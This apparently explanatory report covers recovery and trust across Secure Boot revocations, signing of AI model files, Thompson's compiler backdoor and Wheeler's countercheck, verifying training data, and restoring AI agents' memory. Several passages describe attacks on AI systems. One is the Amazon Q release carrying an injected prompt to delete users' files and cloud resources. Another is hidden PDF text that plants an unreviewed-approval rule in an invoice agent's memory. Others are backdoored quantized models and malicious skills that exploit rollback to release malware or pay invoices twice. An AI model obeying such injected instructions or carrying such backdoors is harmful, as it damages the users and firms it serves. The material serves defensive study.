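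The second program that came with SysReturn was unsigned but harmless. The first had a genuine Microsoft signature, and nobody had tampered with it. But Microsoft had approved a program that loaded other software without the checks Secure Boot requires.

A PC could be attacked even if the recovery software had never been installed on it. An attacker could bring a copy of the signed program to any PC that accepted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software, which most PCs did. Installing the copy required administrator rights, so the flaw was more useful for keeping control of a machine than for breaking in, which makes it worse for recovery. CERT/CC's *Howyar Reloader UEFI bootloader vulnerable to unsigned software execution* (2025), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, warns that code which runs this early can survive restarts and even the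 reinstallation of the operating system. A malicious program could therefore still start Windows after someone had reinstalled it from an uncorrupted image.

According to ESET's timeline, it reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 9 July 2024. The vendors sent a first fix on 20 August, but it introduced another problem with the same cause, so they sent a second on 28 August. Microsoft revoked the old programs on 14 January 2025, 189 days after the report. Until then, even customers who had installed the fixed product were exposed, because an attacker could supply a copy of the old version, which only an entry in DBX could block.

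ESET had detected no real attacks and thought the delay was "quite good compared to similar cases". It was more concerned that Microsoft had signed such an obviously unsafe program, because another security company, Eclypsium, had found a very similar signed program about two years earlier.

ESET recommends remote attestation with a TPM as one way to detect such attacks. This should work on most PCs, because the report sent to the server would show an unexpected boot loader. On a PC that already used one of the recovery products, however, the vulnerable program was the expected boot loader. Its private loading routine probably also skipped measuring whatever it loaded next, since the firmware normally takes that measurement in the standard loading function. The server could then have received a normal report from a compromised machine.

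### Revocation and old recovery media

Revoking a program uses some of the firmware's limited memory. BootHole was a flaw in GRUB, a boot loader that many versions of Linux use. Revoking the affected programs in 2020 took three certificates and 150 hashes. According to Red Hat figures quoted in ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, this used about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a PC typically has for revocations. Some older devices had too little room for all the entries.

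BlackLotus, malware that runs before the operating system, exploited a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the Windows boot loader. Installing a corrected boot manager doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker with administrator rights can reinstall an old one, whose signature is still valid. Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable versions individually, then chose to revoke the 2011 certificate used to sign them all, which takes one entry in the revocation list and also blocks any version Microsoft might have missed.

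That one entry also blocks the boot managers on old recovery media. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out four steps, which have to happen in order:

1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to DB.
2. Install a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to DBX.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware, so that the new boot manager refuses to run if its own number is lower.

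After the third step, existing USB recovery drives, installation discs and network-boot servers can't start the PC until someone updates their boot manager, even if their copy of Windows is intact. An owner who hasn't prepared a new drive may discover the problem only when the PC fails. The recovery media need updating again each time Microsoft raises the minimum version number.

Microsoft warns that the revocation stays in force as long as the device uses Secure Boot, even if the owner reformats the disk. It also warns that a PC which has already moved to the new boot manager won't start after its Secure Boot settings are reset to the defaults, although the NSA says that restoring the factory certificates solves most Secure Boot configuration problems. The factory defaults on these PCs evidently predate the 2023 certificate, and Microsoft supplies a repair program that puts it back.

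Microsoft has therefore been slow to impose the revocation. In its guidance, it promises at least six months' notice before making the revocation compulsory, but gives no date. In July 2026, more than three years after Microsoft first published the guidance, ESET still described the 2011 Windows certificate as due for revocation "soon". The delay leaves many PCs vulnerable to the old boot managers, but revoking the certificate too quickly could prevent owners from repairing their machines.

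### Forgotten boot loaders and expired certificates

Most Linux systems start under Secure Boot using a shim, a small boot loader signed by Microsoft. The shim contains the Linux distributor's own certificate and uses it to check the next boot loader, so the distributor can release updates without going back to Microsoft each time. Microsoft's approval of one shim therefore covers everything the distributor signs with the matching key. ESET found 11 old shims that PCs still accepted. The number of other programs each shim trusted ranged from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred, and many of these programs were old enough to have well-known flaws. One shim accepted a version of GRUB that could load unsigned code through one of its ordinary commands. ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June.

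Because DBX has so little room, the developers of newer shims added a more compact form of revocation. Each program carries a generation number, which its developers raise with every security fix, and the shim refuses any program whose number is too low, so one number can rule out a whole series of old versions. But because the shim enforces this rule rather than the firmware, an attacker can avoid it by installing a shim from before the feature existed. The compact method therefore can't be relied on until somebody has added every older shim to DBX individually, and nobody has a complete list of them. Public records of shim approvals begin only in 2017. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) blames Microsoft for failing to revoke shims with known vulnerabilities.

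ESET explains that the firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. The certificate behind these shims expired on 27 June 2026, but a PC keeps accepting everything signed under it if the certificate is still in DB and absent from DBX. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported in October that all four of Microsoft's 2011 certificates had expired.

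Expiry does affect the updates a PC can receive. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) says that Windows still starts on a PC with expired certificates, but future protection of the startup process may be limited. Maldonado reports that PCs without the 2023 certificates no longer get fixes for that process. Microsoft used one of the expired certificates to authorise changes to DB and DBX, so a PC without its replacement may also be unable to accept new revocations. It would then keep trusting old programs even after they are found to be dangerous.

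### Signing a set of model files

Like Secure Boot and signed recovery software, model signing uses digital signatures, but its task is simpler because the user usually wants one particular model. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing tool it developed with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the format as a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

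Suppose the firm with the invoice agent stores its model as three files of weights, a configuration file, a chat template and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The signing tool computes a hash of each of the six files and lists the files' names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves it separately, so the model's files don't change. To verify the model before a restart, the firm checks the signature on the manifest and hashes the six files again. If someone has altered one character of the chat template, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest and verification fails.

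The signer can use a company certificate, an ordinary key pair, or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to the signer's login identity and records it in a public log. The person verifying the signature has to know which key or identity to expect. Otherwise an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under another name.

The protection also depends on which files the manifest includes. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that the publisher left unsigned. Signing the whole release and verifying it each time the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper finds that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

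According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the standard to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model hub, Kaggle, that signs a model automatically when its author uploads it. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so neither follows CoSAI's advice to sign as early as possible.

### Training data and behaviour

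A signature on a model doesn't guarantee its behaviour, as CoSAI's guide made clear. Nor does it show what data the developer used, unless the manifest also covers the data. Maruseac and colleagues allow datasets in the manifest, but in June 2025 they described standard records of training sources as future work. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers put hashes of their training data in a permanent public log before training begins, so that they couldn't change a model's recorded history unnoticed after a scandal. This would help investigators, but the log would record a poisoned document's hash like any other.

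If a dataset contains poisoned text, a developer with perfectly secure machines will still train on it and sign the resulting model in good faith. Google writes that, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". That is too strong if "trust" includes behaviour.

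The firm may not run the files that the developer signed. Many users prefer a quantized model, which stores its weights less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware, and somebody other than the developer has usually made the conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that whoever converts the model can insert a backdoor and sign the output, and the signature will be as valid as one on a clean conversion. The developer's signature can't verify the converted files because they differ from the originals. The paper proposes that the converter sign a record of the exact inputs and method, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results. A match shows that the smaller model came from the original, but any backdoor already in the original may still be present.

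Secure Boot has an advantage over model signing because people can read the programs being signed. ESET became suspicious of SysReturn because of an odd file, then analyzed the startup program and found the routine that skipped the check. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that nobody can check weights entry by entry. If Microsoft's reviewers missed an unsafe loader in readable code, it seems optimistic to expect a model publisher to catch a backdoor just by looking at the weights before signing.

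If testers do eventually find a backdoor in a model, a hub can take the model down, but copies already saved as recovery images will still pass verification, and each operator has to find out and delete them. The OMS announcement describes no list like DBX that would make every user's software refuse a particular model. Adding the bad model's hash to a shared list would be easy and take only 32 bytes, but it would not cover the quantized and fine-tuned versions that other people had made from the model, which have different hashes and may still contain the backdoor.

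### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025, Amazon released a compromised version of its AI coding agent, the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. An outsider had added a prompt to the extension's public source code, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon built version 1.84.0 from that code and distributed it through the usual marketplace. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the intrusion to an access token with excessive permissions in the build configuration, and said that the added code failed to run because of a syntax error. Amazon withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0.

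A customer who checked the origin of version 1.84.0 would have correctly found that it came from Amazon. The attacker didn't need to corrupt a compiler or steal a signing key, because the instruction was already in the source code that Amazon's release process used. Signing the model's weights wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker hadn't changed them.

A careful reviewer could have recognised the instruction because it was in plain English, whereas a backdoor in model weights can't be found by reading them. Withdrawing a release does not remove it from copies that customers have already made. If a company saved an image of its developers' machines while 1.84.0 was current, the image contains that version, and the image's hash will match on every later restore. The syntax error would make this copy harmless. If the instruction had worked, the company would have to know that the version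 was bad and remove it from the image, or prevent the extension from running until it had updated.

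## Thompson's compiler and the limits of rebuilding from clean source

An operator who no longer trusts a stored recovery image can discard it and build a new one from source code that someone has read. A reviewer of Amazon Q 1.84.0, for example, could have deleted the added instruction and built a clean version. But a program called a compiler must first translate that source into the executable that the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a corrupted compiler can put malicious code into a program whose source is clean, even after someone has cleaned the compiler's own source.

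### Thompson's argument

Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, starts with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

The next stage shows how a compiler can retain information that has been removed from its source. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want \v to stand for a vertical tab. They first have to define \v in the compiler's source as character number 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can change the source to define \v as \v, because the existing executable supplies the number. The number 11 then appears nowhere in the source, but every new executable still contains it.

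In the last stage, an attacker makes two additions to the compiler. The first inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler compiles the Unix login command, so that the command also accepts the attacker's password. The second inserts both additions into the new executable whenever the compiler compiles itself. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result, and deletes both additions from the source. Every compiler later built from the clean source still contains them, and the login command keeps its backdoor with "no trace in source anywhere".

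Restoring or inspecting the source therefore does not help if the operator compiles it with the same compiler. A Naboris customer who rebuilds the image from public source has the same problem, because the customer's measurement will match the administrator's if both use the corrupted compiler. Thompson adds that an attacker could instead corrupt an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that lower-level corruption is harder to detect.

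Thompson did build the compiler, though it was never released. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without realising what it was.

### Wheeler's second compiler

The attack depends on every later compiler descending from the corrupted one. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that brings in a compiler from outside that line, an idea first suggested by Henry Spencer. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the test has four steps:

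1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and check that it reproduces itself exactly. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but a failure means that the tester has the wrong source, settings or tools.
2. Compile the same source with a second, trusted compiler.
3. Use the compiler produced in step 2 to compile the source again.
4. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

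Suppose the suspect is TCC, a small C compiler, and the trusted compiler is GCC. The two translate C into different machine instructions, so the TCC produced in step 2 differs from the suspect. But both come from TCC's source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical outputs when each compiles that source. If the suspect contained Thompson's additions and GCC did not insert the same ones, the output of step 3 would lack them and the comparison would fail.

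When Wheeler tried this on TCC version 0.9.22, the comparison failed although nobody had tampered with anything. TCC mishandled some number conversions, so the copy compiled with TCC generated longer instructions than the copy compiled with GCC. TCC also stored some ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte slots and left the last two bytes unset. Once Wheeler worked around both problems, the files matched exactly. Wheeler also matched GCC 3.0.4 using Intel's compiler, icc 11.0, and tested a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The Lisp comparison failed, and the differences exposed code that checked for a login program.

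The test relies on three main assumptions. The second compiler, and the machine and tools used for the test, must not contain any corruption that affects the result. (The second compiler may be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way.) The second compiler must also interpret the source as its programmers intended. The suspect compiler's source must describe a deterministic compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same input. An attacker could defeat the test by corrupting both compilers in the same way, but the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack.

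A match proves that the executable corresponds to the source. As with Naboris, somebody still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless, but reading source is much easier than reading machine code.

The second compiler also has to be substantially different from the first. Developers have applied the test to GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building a whole operating system, and got identical results on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share so much software.

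### What counts as a model's source

Training turns text into weights somewhat as a compiler turns source into an executable. To repeat the process exactly, an operator would need the training text in its original order, the tokenizer, the training code and its settings, the starting weights, and the random seeds. Restarting partway through also requires a record of the training state at that point. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking fine-tuning, saves the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator along with the weights, because the weights alone could lead to a different result.

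Even this list may be incomplete, because developers often use other models to select or write training text. An earlier model can then pass on something that appears in no source file, as Thompson's compiler did. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) considers the closest parallel, coding agents that generate new versions of themselves, and points out that the root of trust in such systems will often no longer be human.

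### Repeating a training run bit for bit

Training is hard to repeat exactly because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU combine them in different orders.

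Fixing the order on one type of machine is easier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic training software with "minimal performance overhead", built partly to make faults easier to trace. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a Thinking Machines Lab experiment with a much larger overhead, in which an eight-billion-parameter model gave identical output 1,000 times but lost about 61.5 per cent of its throughput.

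Getting the same bits on different types of machine takes more work. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this for a whole pretraining run in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Their software library, RepOps, fixes the order of every sum and the rounding rules on all supported hardware. One seed determines the order of the documents, however many GPUs take part. They published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps and a model checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result. A full replay on one GPU of the type they used would take more than two years, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

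Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, they trained their model on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Their model scored 50.1 on a set of ten tests, against 61.5 for OLMo.

A replay of this kind is closer to the first step of Wheeler's test than to the whole test. The proprietary RepOps library runs both the original training and the replay, so malicious code in RepOps could produce the same corrupted weights both times. The counterpart of Wheeler's second compiler would be a separately written library that follows exactly the same rounding rules. Standard software can't fill that role because it rounds differently and would produce different weights even without tampering.

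### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a check that does not require repeating the training exactly. They define a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor that particular data produced particular weights. In their protocol, the developer hands over the data, the code and settings, and a series of model checkpoints.

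A dishonest developer might invent a second dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. Requiring the developer to compute the random seed from a hash of the dataset prevents this, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document changes both, so the developer can't craft documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training.

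The developer might also invent the checkpoints. To detect this, the auditor measures how well a checkpoint W has memorised a document d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues found that M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then declines. If the documents claimed for a stretch of training show no such peak, the model probably didn't train on them then. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way adds about 1.3 per cent to the compute needed for training. The auditor can also use more compute to retrain suspicious stretches and check that the weights come out close to the reported ones.

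In experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, these methods exposed missing data, artificial checkpoints and records stitched together from two runs. Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of documents they have never seen. Extra data equal to 5 per cent of one stretch of training caused a visible jump in the weights, and retraining confirmed it. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses smaller additions and small direct edits to the weights, and so can't yet find inserted backdoors, which is a serious gap when checking a recovery image.

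The seed rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it. The rule therefore can't cover much of an agent's post-training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same limit, and lists proving that a model did not train on certain data as a separate unsolved problem.

Membership inference attacks use a model's outputs, rather than training records, to estimate whether a document was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody knows how often these tests give false positives. Finding out would require comparable models trained without the document, and retraining a large model for that purpose is impractical. Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from specially planted text.

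### Audits of fine-tuning and proofs that keep data secret

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent pays another company to fine-tune its model. Under ReplayAudit, that company records a hash of every training step and seals the records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. The results have to match exactly, since any tolerance would leave room for small hidden changes. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching hardware and software. The method made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13.4 to 49.9 per cent slower, depending on text length.

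Random checks can miss a rare deviation. If the auditor picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking a single bad step is 5 per cent, and the chance of picking at least one of ten bad steps is 41 per cent. Xia and colleagues therefore pick more of the steps with unusual reported values. Compared with random selection, this cut auditing time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests for an altered learning rate, but increased it by 38 per cent in a test for skipped updates, which left less of a trace.

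They don't cover harmful data that the company openly declares. If the examples about harbour dues are in the dataset the company supplied, every repeated step will match.

These audits also require the developer to reveal data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that, because it proves a statement about secret information without disclosing the information. But *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that such proofs require too much computation when they cover the training of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) leaves training out of the proof. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how the model performs on them. This takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of one to two billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. A backdoored model would pass if none of the texts contained the trigger.

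A dishonest developer who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model to pass the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either didn't specify when the developer sees the audit data or trusted the developer's training data or model.

### A source that nobody can read

Suppose volunteers replay every step of Open-1B and every hash matches. If RepOps is sound, they have shown that nobody trained the model on undeclared documents or edited its weights afterwards. That would close the gap Choi and colleagues left. Donaghy and colleagues also claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", but that requires the auditor to be able to tell from the documents what a model would learn from them.

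The collection contains 332 million documents, so reading one a minute, day and night, would take more than 600 years. Software can search for known kinds of bad text, but a few poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor, and a replay would reproduce it.

Wheeler's test checks whether a compiler's executable corresponds to source code that people can read. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) points out that an analyst could find Thompson's additions even in the executable, as particular machine instructions. Weights can't be read that way, and proving that they correspond to a collection of documents would only link them to something else that nobody can fully check for malice.

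The record becomes more useful once somebody has identified a bad document by other means. Open-1B trained on each document at most once, in a known order, so an operator could look up the step that used the bad document, go back to the last checkpoint before that step, and train again without it. The operator would also have to search for near-copies, because Donaghy and colleagues did not remove all of them. If the document came halfway through training, retraining would take about two weeks on the original 48 GPUs.

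## Restoring an agent's memory, instructions and workspace

An agent's memory, instructions and workspace are much easier to restore than its weights. They are mostly text files, so an operator can copy them back in seconds, and anybody can read them. But the agent has to write to many of these files to do its job, so an attacker who misleads the agent can change them too. The agent also acts on mailboxes, bank accounts and other systems that its backups don't cover, and restoring the agent doesn't undo what it did there.

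### Why a malicious write looks legitimate

Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a PDF with a line of white text on the last page, saying to remember that this supplier's invoices need no second check. The agent treats the line as an instruction and adds it to its memory file. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the firm's computers. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* uses the term "self-state attack" for the next step, in which the hijacked agent uses its legitimate permissions to corrupt its own memory, instructions or configuration.

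The operating system can record which account wrote to the file, the type of operation, how many bytes it added and when. The same agent may have added a line of the same length an hour earlier because a manager asked it to. The two writes differ only in what the text means and why the agent wrote it.

This can be put formally. For a file R, let A(R) be the operations an attacker induces and L(R) the legitimate ones, and let π(x) be the information about operation x that reaches a particular defence. If

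π(a) = π(ℓ) for some a in A(R) and some ℓ in L(R),

a defence that decides on this information alone has to treat the two operations the same way, and either allow both or block both. The researchers don't claim that every attack overlaps with a legitimate write like this. A defence that also read the text, or knew what task the agent was working on, might be able to tell them apart.

### Blocking and detecting malicious writes

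To measure the problem, the researchers built a small agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. They gave it coding, research questions, system operations and general office tasks. For the natural runs, they ran each of 20 tasks three times. The agent changed its self-state in the ordinary course of work in 32 of these 60 runs.

The researchers compared these with 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, malicious text reached the agent through a message, a file or a tool's output, and the agent saved malicious content that persisted. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the operation themselves from the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable. Those 20 runs test what a hijacked agent could do, but not whether an attacker could get the agent to do it.

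The researchers first tried to block changes to the main memory file. An agent can overwrite the file, add to it, shorten it, replace it, delete it, or restore its own write permission and then overwrite it. Marking the file read-only stopped only the first three. Transferring ownership to the administrator also stopped the agent from restoring its write permission, but the agent could still replace or delete the file because those actions depend on its permissions for the folder. Three stronger Linux mechanisms (the immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

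Detectors raise an alarm after the write instead of blocking it. The table shows how many attack runs and natural runs each detector flagged. Totals below 55 or 60 mean the detector could not classify the remaining runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attack runs flagged | Natural runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the self-state files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches rules about those files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
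| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual patterns in which programs touch which files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model, all work together | Unusual size or timing of writes | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical model, each kind of work separately | The same | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Size, timing and related features, learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
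| Decision tree (CART) | The same | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| Small sum of trees (FIGS) | The same | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 natural runs in which the agent had changed its self-state and none of the other 28, so it was detecting changes rather than attacks. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could classify only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15, or 27 per cent of the total. If a firm ran 1,000 sessions and one contained an attack, a detector with the tree's rates would raise about 50 false alarms and probably miss the attack. These figures are rough because the natural runs came from only 20 tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the tree's false-alarm rate is 0 to 13 per cent.

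The researchers suggest handling changes to an agent's self-state as a separate step. For instance, the agent could propose a change to its instructions, and a separate trusted program would decide whether to make it. The operating system could then distinguish an approved update from any other write. The researchers did not build or test such a system, and an attacker might still be able to deceive the approver.

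### Backups the agent cannot reach

If blocking and detection both fail, the operator can restore the files from a backup. In the recovery experiment, the researchers took a snapshot of the agent's state, made one legitimate update, corrupted the files and restored the snapshot. They tested backups kept under a separate, protected account and backups kept under the agent's own account.

| Where the backups were | What the attack did | Did the backups survive? | Did the restore work? | Legitimate updates lost |
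|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected account | Corrupted the files | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Agent's own account | Corrupted the files | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Protected account | Corrupted the files and destroyed any backups it could reach | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Agent's own account | Corrupted the files and destroyed any backups it could reach | No | No | Not applicable |

The researchers then tested protected backups against eight attacks on different kinds of files. Each time, they recovered the original bytes exactly, and the agent passed a health check. NIST's draft recommends a similar separation for firmware.

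Every successful restore in the table lost one legitimate update because the researchers had made exactly one after the snapshot. To estimate how much a restore would lose in ordinary use, they counted changes in 236 clean sessions. The median session changed one self-state file or group of files. The average ranged from 0.15 for coding to 2.09 for system operations, so a coding agent would lose almost nothing by going back one session. Multiplying these figures by the number of sessions in a month doesn't give the month's loss, because an agent often changes the same file repeatedly.

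### Choosing a snapshot from before the corruption

The researchers knew which snapshot was clean because they had taken it just before they corrupted the files. An operator has to work out which one is clean, and the experiment did not test any way to do that. An older snapshot is less likely to contain the corruption, but restoring it loses more of the agent's legitimate work.

Suppose the firm takes a snapshot of the invoice agent every night and keeps the latest 14.

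| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, night | The firm takes its last clean snapshot |
| 1 March, morning | The supplier's PDF adds the rule to the agent's memory |
| 1 March, night | The firm takes the first snapshot that contains the rule |
| 14 March, night | The backup system deletes the snapshot of 28 February |
| 20 March | The supplier sends a false invoice, and the agent approves it without a second check |
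| 21 March, morning | An accountant notices |

On 21 March, the firm has snapshots from 7 to 20 March, all containing the rule. An operator who thought the trouble began with the false invoice would probably choose the snapshot of 19 March. The restore would succeed and every hash would match, but the agent would approve the next false invoice too.

If a firm takes a snapshot every s days and discovers a corruption D days after it began, the newest clean snapshot may be up to D + s days old, so the firm must keep snapshots for at least that long to be sure of having a clean one. In this example, 21 days would have been enough, but nobody knows D in advance. Even with a clean snapshot, the firm would lose nearly three weeks of legitimate notes if it restored the whole memory.

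Once somebody has recognised the rule, the firm can search the old snapshots for its wording to find out when it first appeared, or delete the rule from the current memory. A backdoor in the weights would have no wording to search for. Recovery is harder when the agent behaves oddly and nobody knows which of its notes is causing it.

Delays like the one in the example are normal for attacks on memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. Of the 34 attacks that poisoned an agent's memory or the documents it searches, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the poisoned content. Some agents keep only a short history of snapshots. According to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose agent Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default. It takes them before it edits files, so a busy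 project might use up all 20 in a day.

Automatic rollback doesn't remove the problem. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that takes regular snapshots and has a second model examine risky tool calls. If that model classifies a call as caused by an injected instruction, the harness rolls back and restricts the agent's tools. The design reduced successful attacks by about 42 per cent on average compared with an unprotected agent, but it also filters incoming text and limits tool permissions, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of rollback. In the invoice example, the suspicious action comes 19 days after the malicious write, so a snapshot from shortly before that action would still contain the rule.

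### Rolling back when the outside world does not

An agent may be unsafe to resume even from a clean snapshot that was restored exactly. After a rollback, the agent relies on facts from its earlier work, such as that a test passed, that a user gave an approval, or that it has not yet made a payment. Wu and colleagues require these facts to be consistent with a single valid history, and call this execution continuity. Whether a rollback preserves it depends on the recovery boundary, the set of things a snapshot restores.

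| Recovery boundary | Systems tested | What the snapshot holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, task progress, intermediate results | Project files, running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files, with separate handling of the conversation | Running programs, files outside the project |
| Operating system or virtual machine | E2B | All the files and working memory of an isolated machine | Anything stored outside that machine |

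Restoring an agent's memory, instructions and workspace does not restore the outside world. Castro and Liskov's file server largely avoided this problem because its deterministic replicas held the whole state of the service. An agent's model may choose differently when it repeats a step, and the agent may already have sent an email that it can't take back.

Wu and colleagues built working attacks that exploit this gap. In one, a user asks Hermes to remove malware from a software project, check the result and release it. Hermes takes a snapshot of the project before editing it, so the snapshot contains the malware. It then removes the malware, and the project passes a security scan. But the agent is following a skill written by the attacker, with instructions to look for a release file that doesn't exist. The release fails, and the skill includes advice for the user to roll back to the snapshot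 and continue. Rolling back to the unaltered snapshot restores the malware, but the agent still has its genuine record of the successful scan, so it skips the scan and releases the infected project.

Another attack makes an agent pay an invoice twice. The agent runs on LangGraph, which takes a snapshot after each step. The user approves the payment, and LangGraph saves that approval. In the next step, the agent pays the invoice and then requests the receipt from another service, which the attacker controls. That service returns an error, so the step never finishes and LangGraph doesn't save a record of the payment. When the agent resumes from the last snapshot, it finds an approved invoice that appears to be unpaid, and pays it again.

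In a third attack, a rollback leads the agent to act on the wrong target. Cline, a coding agent, is setting up mail forwarding for a test mailbox when it switches to a real mailbox to inspect it. An attacker's service causes an error, and the user rolls back only the agent's task history. The agent returns to the point where it was about to create the forwarding rule for the test mailbox. The mail service still has the real mailbox selected, so the rule forwards the real mail.

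### Failures in 1,735 runs

Wu and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a rollback can break execution continuity. To see how often these failures occur, they ran each of five systems on the same 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run and checked the result. A run could show more than one failure.

| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
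|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs | A record says that a settings file passed its check, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The conversation says that a repair passed its tests, but the files date from before the repair | 489 (28.2%) |
| The outside world has changed since the snapshot | A restored mailing list includes somebody who has left the company | 198 (11.4%) |
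| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses the defect that the previous selection found | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| An action's effect remains, but the record of it is gone | The agent pays an invoice twice | 40 (2.3%) |

The high figures count hazards rather than attacks, and they count them broadly, because Wu and colleagues included any mismatch where the item could affect the outcome of the task. But they also tried to build an attack from each of 30 sampled failures, using a malicious skill, and succeeded every time. The 2.3 per cent for lost records probably understates the risk for agents that handle payments or send messages, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

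Widening the recovery boundary, so that more state is saved and restored together, helps with failures inside that boundary. E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine, had no missing or inconsistent state in its 347 runs. But in 175 of those runs, repeating a step gave a materially different result, and in 55, the outside world had changed in a way that mattered. Hermes and Cline restore files and conversation separately, and in most of their runs the restored files and conversation came from different points in time.

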